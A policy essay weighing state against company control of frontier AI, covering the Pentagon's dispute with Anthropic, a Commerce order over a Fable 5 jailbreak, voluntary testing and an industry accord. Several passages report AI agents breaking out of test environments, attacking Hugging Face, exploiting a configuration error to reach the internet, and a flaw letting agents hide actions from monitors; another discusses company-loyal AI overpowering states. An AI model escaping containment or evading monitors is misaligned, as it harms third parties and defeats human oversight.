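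The department also had a practical worry after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to a court opinion quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*, the question raised doubts about whether the software might stop working and endanger troops. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that operation, but an officer planning the next one might still have preferred a supplier that did not ask such questions.

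Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply-chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too valuable to do without. There would have been little to argue about if he had ended the contract, because Lin agreed that the department may choose its suppliers.

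On 27 February, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Taken literally, this barred a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its payroll. Hours after that, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, as Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026). One company's refusal does little to restrain a government that can quickly turn to a competitor.

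After the posts, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March arguing that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or "backdoors". He also complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

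### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the laws' wording differs.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
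| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September, by two votes to one |

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked both the government-wide ban and the designation under Section 3252, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. The United States had attacked Iran the day after the social media posts.

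By August the government had abandoned its main technical claim. Anthropic had shown, and nobody disputed, that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. Replacing the model requires a new version, which the military tests first. So the government argued instead that it could not trust the company. Its lawyers said that a model is too large and opaque to inspect like a piece of hardware. This is largely true of every company's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" systems.

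Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Section 3252 applied to hostile saboteurs, not to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The department admitted that it had skipped required steps. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's broader claims, that the government had breached the separation of powers.

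The D.C. Circuit read Section 4713 much more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive doesn't matter. On free speech, the majority found that the department acted because the contract talks had failed. The department had tolerated years of Anthropic's public advocacy and kept trying to do business with the company. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful terms that officials dislike.

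Each court may have read its own statute correctly, but their accounts of why Hegseth acted are hard to reconcile. Lin's is more convincing. Michael had listed the company's behaviour in the press among his reasons, and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" when he announced the ban. Security also did not require him to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to defence. The years of tolerance count in the government's favour, but they show only that officials could put up with general criticism, not that they would accept a public refusal during a negotiation. In April, while the label was still in force, Anthropic was discussing its new Mythos model with senior White House officials, and news reports said the NSA had begun to use the model.

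The courts gave Anthropic partial protection. Lin blocked the widest measures within a month and later made her order permanent. But the department had given its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and that period ended on about 1 September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled. A company can therefore lose the customer before it wins such a case. Politics may also have influenced the results, since President Biden appointed Lin and President Trump appointed both judges in the D.C. Circuit majority, although Henderson is also a Republican appointee.

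National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the designation under Section 4713 remains in force despite the California ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says such petitions are unlikely to succeed, but that this one has better odds than usual because of the dissent and the conflict with the California court.

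If the ruling stands, the government will have gained a broad new power from a dispute over one contract. National Law Review suggests that the power could cover a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. Presidents of either party could use it against an AI developer whose terms they dislike, including terms meant to stop presidents from misusing AI.

The lawsuits also made public the memo, the emails and the formal determination. No official had volunteered these documents, and the department had not shown them even to Anthropic until the company sued. Outsiders can judge the government's motives here only because a court made it hand over its file.

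### The order on Fable 5

Nobody has obtained a comparable file on the Commerce Department's order of 12 June. The department's letter gave no details, so most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, the company the order restricted. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

The order covered two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public on 9 June, has safeguards that block most hacking tasks. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards removed, and only selected customers could use it. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a timeline from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that researchers at Amazon had used Fable to learn how to carry out a cyberattack, and that this led to the order.

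Anthropic replied that the evidence, which officials had described only verbally, amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable had found a few minor, known flaws that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. American and British government testers, among others, had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

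Officials had better grounds than this reply suggests. Anthropic had argued that its first Mythos model was too dangerous to release widely. If the new one was dangerous too, only Fable's safeguards kept a hacking tool out of public hands, and a small flaw in them might lead to a larger one. Nobody in government could have known on a Friday afternoon how large the flaw was. Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, discovered it, which makes it harder to dismiss as an excuse invented by the company's enemies. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity researcher who thought Anthropic had brought this on itself by describing its product as a munition in every press release.

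The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was badly suited to the danger. It barred foreign nationals from using the models, so an American criminal could have kept his access while Anthropic's foreign engineers lost theirs. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not itself require the general shutdown. The department probably chose export controls because they were the fastest tool it had, not because nationality mattered. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

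The government also took no action against GPT-5.5. If that model could do the same things, the order gave little protection while it lasted. If one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall, hardly any model could stay on the market, because no company knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak.

On 26 June the government first let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for selected government organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards against the problem the Amazon researchers found. Fable now passed some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. When public access resumed on 1 July, some users complained that Fable refused basic biology questions and routine programming work.

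The order did lead a developer to repair a specific weakness in under three weeks. Outsiders don't know how serious the weakness was, so they can't judge whether the repair justified cutting off a product that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people could use. A private request might have produced the same fix, or the company might have spent a month disputing it.

The order would have been hard to challenge in court. The main American export-control law exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary rules on judicial review, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. Anthropic negotiated instead. At least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to the commerce secretary and the national cyber director to raise concerns about the order, according to The National. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI policy in 2025, said he could not tell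 whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and months later outsiders still cannot tell.

### Voluntary tests with secret rules

The government already had a unit that could have checked the Amazon finding. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had voluntary agreements with the leading developers to examine models before release for risks such as hacking and biological weapons. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the executive order of 2 June to build on that work because so much of the government's expertise was at CAISI.

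Officials wrote the order somewhat hastily. In late May the White House invited technology executives to a signing, then abruptly postponed it, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The final text was nearly the same as the draft. The main change cut the government's maximum head start over other partners from 90 days to 30, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

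McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* reports that the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency had 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability, which would determine which models count as "covered". They would also design a voluntary framework for reviewing those models. The NSA defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it has good experts for the job but also a reason to want whatever security flaws a new model can find. This arrangement is nearly the opposite of the separation between testing and military use that some reformers recommend.

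CAISI lost influence almost immediately. About a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, as the story was titled in Hindustan Times, adds that the White House had made CAISI take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In April, the White House had asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his start. Some officials linked the request to the feud over Claude.

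There is a case for moving the testing to security agencies, which could keep it secret. If the government reported publicly that a model was unusually good at breaking into hospital networks, criminals would know which model to try first. Developers could also train a model to do well on a test they had seen. A White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing and working closely together, but some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, wanted it to have more resources and responsibility. Even if secrecy was justified, sidelining the most experienced testers in the month the government first pulled a model off the market was poor management.

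Later in June the administration applied the new approach to OpenAI, asking it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to users the government had approved. OpenAI agreed to a preview for a small group of partners, which it called a short-term step towards wider availability, and released the models more widely in July. By then, two people had told CNBC that the government was deciding which organisations could use the restricted models of both OpenAI and Anthropic. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this account with the White House's statement that participation is "voluntary".

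Compliance is formally voluntary, since the executive order contains no penalty for refusing. But OpenAI received the request within weeks of seeing its main rival lose two products overnight, and a sensible executive would have agreed whether or not officials threatened anything. The best test of whether companies can refuse in practice would be one that declined and suffered no retaliation. No developer is known to have declined, so for now "voluntary" mainly describes the legal position. Agreeing to a request also leaves a company with no order to challenge in court.

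The agencies finished the testing framework in August, close to the 1 August deadline. On 9 September, a coalition letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, thanked Trump for his efforts and urged him to release the framework. CBS News (2026) reported the next day that it was still unpublished, and by mid-October it had still not been made public.

The government could classify the test questions and still publish how officials choose which models to review, how long a review may take, who approves the list of users and how a company can object. Developers and customers need this information, and it would not help hackers. A lawyer for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told The National that nobody knows what factors the officials use. That secrecy also prevents honest officials from proving that they acted fairly.

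### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The government acted more openly in September. On the 29th, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the White House published. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

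Its main achievement is that six competitors accepted the same commitments at the same time, after several of their models had broken into other organisations' computers that summer. If only one company hires an auditor, it may worry that its rivals will save the money and release sooner. A shared promise reduces that worry only while each company believes the others are keeping it.

After the signing, on 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to oversee this work and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Since June the president had added an intelligence chief to the agencies that already had a part in deciding what happens to a new model: the Treasury, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency and the Commerce Department. Congress created none of these arrangements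 for AI, so the next president could drop them as easily as this one set them up, or use them differently.

The first firm deadline is 31 December, when the companies are due to have hired their safety auditors. It will be easy to see who has met it, but harder to find out what the auditors discover unless the companies or the Force publish the results. The accord gives the administration no lawful way to penalize a company that misses the deadline. A company may still keep a promise that no court would enforce because it fears a supply-chain label or an export order, both of which the administration used on Anthropic earlier in the year. That fear might make the accord work better than its text suggests, but compliance would then depend on which companies the president is prepared to punish.

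### How the European Union and Britain compare

The European Union has set out its powers over general-purpose AI models in a statute, the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and require the company to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its demands for information, hear the company before fining it, and defend the fine in court if the company appeals.

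Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that received a letter like the one on Fable could look up the rule behind it. But the European procedure would probably be slower, and a few weeks of formal correspondence is a long time if a model is helping people hack into hospitals. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so there is too little evidence to judge whether it uses them well. The Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes, so it would not have settled the dispute over Claude and autonomous weapons. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it cannot stop an American company from building one.

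Britain's AI Security Institute has almost no legal power. It examines models because the companies let it, as Anthropic did before releasing Fable, and it publishes many of its findings. In December 2025 it reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that the best-protected models now took experts hours to break instead of minutes. In the case of the Fable order, this finding supports Anthropic's claim that no safeguard is perfect, but it also suggests that officials would do better to ask how much work an attacker would need to do.

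The British institute depends on the companies' goodwill for access, which it might lose if it published something damaging. But its reports let other researchers check the work of the government's experts, and let the public see whether a model has improved. The American unit used to publish such reports too. In late 2024, under its former name, it published joint results with the British institute on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

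## Company control as the alternative, and how to weigh the risks

The US government's first months of controlling frontier AI gave people good reasons to want someone else in charge. The obvious alternative is the companies, which already decide what to train and usually when to release it. Demsetz's test applies to them too, so their record matters as much as the state's.

### What the companies did in 2026

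In July, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* adds that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in May, more than two months earlier.

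OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Their analysis therefore left out most of the period when OpenAI's staff could have prevented the attack. Outsiders know about the missed warnings because OpenAI described them in its own report. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

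Liability, competition and reputation, which Bate trusts to restrain private firms, did not make OpenAI act on the warnings. They may have had more effect afterwards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. It paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found several ways to reach the live internet. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

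Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. It put off pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work.

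So companies will sometimes stop without being ordered to, even when stopping hurts them. But they also decide when to start again, and outsiders often have to take their word that the problem is gone. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers had not verified this. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

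### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In 2023 Anthropic became the first developer to publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

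Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. The main reason, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The old pledge also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could force a very expensive pause.

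Under the February policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations, though neither is likely to arise often. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic will seldom be sure of a large lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is under control, and Anthropic has yet to match them. To get that evidence, Anthropic would need good information about its rivals' private systems.

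The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They point out that the pledge always had an escape clause, which by the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to a pledge that nobody would keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. But it still largely judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the reports, and an outside reviewer has to check them only in narrow circumstances.

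Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge is a good argument against leaving control with companies. If no company can be expected to keep such a promise while its rivals carry on, somebody has to bind the rivals too. A company can also rewrite its own rules quickly. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July.

Even so, the delay in November shows that Anthropic was willing to do more than its policy required. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz answers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

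### Companies that ask for rules

The companies now say that voluntary restraint is not enough. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Two days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and that developers must improve their models more slowly.

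On 30 November he called for the government to have power to block the training or release of a model. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work. Hours later Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, adds that Microsoft's AI chief saw "no path forward without regulation".

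David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups cannot. Stigler's theory would predict this. Amodei answers part of the objection by proposing that the law cover only frontier developers, though a start-up would then face the costs just as it became a serious rival. Exempting small models also carries a risk, since people can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

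The details of Amodei's plan are some evidence against regulatory capture. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause, and both would burden Anthropic. But Anthropic's draft bill would have made the government go to court before it could halt a model. A slowdown that binds everyone also tends to preserve the leader's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Karpf agrees that a race between unregulated companies is dangerous, but he does not think the industry should police itself.

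People who would disguise a bid for market share as concern for safety would be poor guardians of a dangerous technology. Suspicion of the executives' motives is therefore a reason to write the rules without them rather than to give their companies control. A coalition of advocacy groups took this view in a letter to the Senate from ARI (2026), asking for binding standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

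### Could a company overpower a state?

Even a careful company might become too powerful. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) begins by observing that people increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already use it to find flaws before attackers do, and police and armies may eventually depend on it too. This dependence is tolerable while several companies have equally good systems, because a government can use one company's AI to guard against another's.

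Cotra expects this balance to break down if AI begins to do most AI research. In an invented example, the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. Its systems are about 19 per cent more capable than the rival's if capability doubles every year, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. The government might then be able to defend itself against the leading company's AI only by using that company's AI.

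The company could train its systems to put its chief executive's orders first and sell them to the police and the army. Or it could keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Both dangers resemble the hidden loyalties and exclusive access that Forethought describes, with a whole company as the plotter.

The usual reply is that competition and law still bind firms. Hadshar notes that no company earns even 1 per cent of the world's income. Companies have no police and cannot tax anyone, and their data centres stand on land that some government controls. Anthropic switched off two models in June because of a single letter. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, adds that American regulators have scrutinised Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia over competition, and that a new European directive makes companies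 liable, without proof of fault, for harm from defective software.

This is a good description of the present, and Cotra agrees that the top companies are now close together. But she argues that if one of them pulled ahead, competition would no longer restrain it, and a government that relied on its systems for defence would hesitate to sue it. Kalash warns of a similar conflict of interest if the state owns part of a company and so profits from its success. One of Cotra's readers replied that the executive branch is more likely to take over the companies before any of them outgrows the state, which would also concentrate power.

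Regulators could try to keep several companies evenly matched, but Cotra worries that a tighter race would leave each of them less time for safety. She suggests instead requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly retraining them.

The first rule would prevent exclusive access, but it could also put dangerous systems on the market. According to Ya Libnan, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release. Under Cotra's rule, the companies would have to stop using those models or sell them anyway. To limit company power, both rules would also need an outside inspector with real authority to check compliance.

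### Whom the public trusts

Most Americans want the government to control AI but doubt that it will do so well. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that in a September AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the same poll, 67 per cent disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. In May, two-thirds had expected government policy to fail to ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026).

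They do not trust the companies either. Large majorities in the May poll thought AI companies promote the technology to gain power and replace workers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, found that people tended to doubt companies would manage AI responsibly on their own, and wanted companies and the government to share the job. Very few wanted to stop AI completely.

Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a poll of 1,566 voters, which deserves some caution because the consultancy behind it sells advice on public opinion. When asked which of eight large technology companies they most trusted to develop AI responsibly, 59 per cent chose none of them or could not name one. The poll also found that 58 per cent wanted more federal regulation and 83 per cent distrusted Congress to regulate responsibly, so at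 least 41 per cent held both views.

Voters asked to pick one overseer for AI are divided. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. The industry was the most common single choice, but 61 per cent chose some part of government. The poll is a year old and predates both the attack on Hugging Face and the order against Anthropic.

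Trust varies more between countries than within the United States. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) surveyed 12 mostly middle-income countries. About eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but about four in ten or fewer did in Chile, Colombia and Peru. A median of 43 per cent trusted China to do it, 35 per cent the United States and 34 per cent the European Union.

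These polls measure confidence, and the public can be wrong about who would do better. But they are relevant to what is feasible, because officials and companies would both find it hard to ask the public for patience after a mistake.

### A way to compare the two dangers

The choice between state and company control depends on more than the chance of each disaster. State control is the better choice if the catastrophe risk that it actually removes is greater than the tyranny risk that it adds, multiplied by how much worse tyranny would be. In symbols, this means

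C × r × s > T × k

- C is the chance of a catastrophe if companies stay in control.
- r is the share of that chance that good policy could remove in principle.
- s is the share of the removable risk that a real state would manage to remove.
- T is the chance of tyranny that state control adds.
- k is how many times as bad a tyranny would be as a catastrophe.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, and a perfect government would cut it to 5 per cent. A real government that achieves 40 per cent of that reduction would cut the chance by 2 percentage points. If controlling AI also adds 1 percentage point to the risk of tyranny, the policy breaks even when tyranny is twice as bad as the catastrophe.

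Someone who thinks tyranny is four times as bad should reject the policy on these numbers. To change that person's mind, the state would have to remove 4 points instead of 2, or 80 per cent of what is possible. Few of the governments that fought COVID-19 came close to that.

People who disagree about state control usually dispute different numbers. The table shows the starting example adjusted to fit each view, again with invented figures.

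| View | What it changes | Catastrophe risk removed | Tyranny risk added | Control is worth it if tyranny is less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | Nothing | 2 points | 1 point | 2 times as bad |
| Strong state control | Chance of catastrophe is 30% | 6 points | 1 point | 6 times as bad |
| Governments will get it wrong | State achieves 10% | 0.5 points | 1 point | half as bad |
| State power is the greater danger | Control adds 4 points of tyranny risk | 2 points | 4 points | half as bad |
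| Capable state under constraint | State achieves 30%, control adds 0.25 points | 1.5 points | 0.25 points | 6 times as bad |
| Companies can manage the risk | Chance of catastrophe is 2% | 0.4 points | 1 point | 0.4 times as bad |

People who doubt the state's competence and people who fear its power reach the same result, but different evidence should persuade them. Several years of excellent decisions by government testers ought to reassure the doubters but might alarm the others, since a state that controls AI skilfully is also better able to misuse it. The doubters can go further and argue that s is negative, because a government that took over AI development to beat China, for example, might make a catastrophe more likely.

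Cotra's argument affects T, the risk of tyranny under state control minus the risk under company control. Company control carries some risk of tyranny too, because executives could attempt the kind of coup that Forethought describes. If the risk is 3 per cent under company control and 4 per cent under state control, state control adds 1 point of tyranny risk. If the risk under company control is instead 5 per cent, state control reduces tyranny risk by 1 point and also removes some catastrophe risk, so it is the better choice whatever the value of k.

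### What checks and partial measures change

Checks on the state usually have a drawback, because a court or a second agency can delay a justified order. In the table, they reduce what the state achieves from 40 to 30 per cent and the added risk of tyranny from 1 point to a quarter of a point. The risk of catastrophe is therefore half a point higher than without the checks, and the risk of tyranny three-quarters of a point lower. On these figures, the checks are worth having for anyone who thinks tyranny is at least two-thirds as bad as the catastrophe. But if they slowed officials so much that the state achieved only 5 per cent, it would remove a quarter of a point of catastrophe risk and add a quarter of a point of tyranny risk. Anyone who thinks tyranny is even slightly worse than the catastrophe would then do better to leave the companies in charge.

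Control also comes in degrees, and each step should be weighed separately because the total can look worthwhile even when the last step is not. Suppose mandatory testing and incident reports would remove 1 point of catastrophe risk and add 0.1 points of tyranny risk. Putting all development into one national project would remove another point of catastrophe risk but add 0.9 points of tyranny risk. Together they make up the starting example, which breaks even when tyranny is twice as bad as the catastrophe. Separately, the testing and reports are worthwhile unless tyranny is more than ten times as bad, but the project stops being worthwhile once tyranny is about 1.1 times as bad. Someone who thinks tyranny is four times as bad should support the testing and reports and oppose the project.

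### Why published estimates do not settle it

Nobody has measured any of these five numbers, and the published estimates are mostly personal judgements about differently defined events. According to AP, Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". He did not derive that figure from a model or past cases, and the phrase could include a tyranny as well as an accident. Davidson's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States cannot be used for T, because it includes coups by company executives.

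Combining such figures can give almost any answer. If we used Amodei's 25 per cent as C and kept the other assumptions about what a state can achieve, control would remove 5 points. If we then took T from Caplan's estimate for a lasting totalitarian world government, about half a point per century, control would seem worthwhile unless tyranny was more than ten times as bad. But Caplan was estimating the total chance of one kind of regime, and the two men had different periods in mind.

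The numbers also affect one another. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, and so is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. A company that expects an inspection may become more careful before any inspector arrives, which would lower C. Or it may do only what the rules require and stop looking for dangers they do not mention. A catastrophe could also lead frightened voters to accept a tyranny, so preventing catastrophe would remove some of the risk of tyranny.

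Lock-in causes a deeper problem with k, because the result depends mostly on rare permanent outcomes, which are the ones people know least about. Suppose nine in ten tyrannies would end eventually and be about as bad as a catastrophe from which the world recovers, while the tenth would be permanent and 100 times as bad. The average tyranny would then be 10.9 times as bad as the catastrophe, and in the starting example even a perfect government could not justify the added risk. But if one in ten catastrophes killed everyone, and we counted that as 100 times as bad too, the average catastrophe would also be 10.9 times as bad as a recoverable one, and k would fall back to 1.

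Some people would treat a permanent loss as infinitely bad. The method then gives no usable answer, because even the slightest chance of lock-in would rule out any control, while even the slightest chance of extinction would require it.

Even without infinities, honest estimates may span ranges too wide to be useful. Suppose someone thinks C could be anywhere from 1 to 30 per cent, r from 20 to 80 per cent, s from 10 to 70 per cent and T from 0.1 to 5 percentage points. Control might then remove anywhere from 0.02 to 16.8 percentage points of catastrophe risk. Depending on the combination of values, the break-even point could be anywhere from tyranny being 0.004 times as bad as the catastrophe to 168 times as bad.

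When the ranges are this wide, a policy that people can reconsider has an advantage that the formula leaves out. If control adds 1 point of tyranny risk spread evenly over 20 years, a law that expires after five years adds a quarter of a point before Congress has to review what the state has achieved. The benefit is also only a quarter as large, but legislators would have better estimates of s and T when they voted again. This works only if they are still free to let the law lapse.
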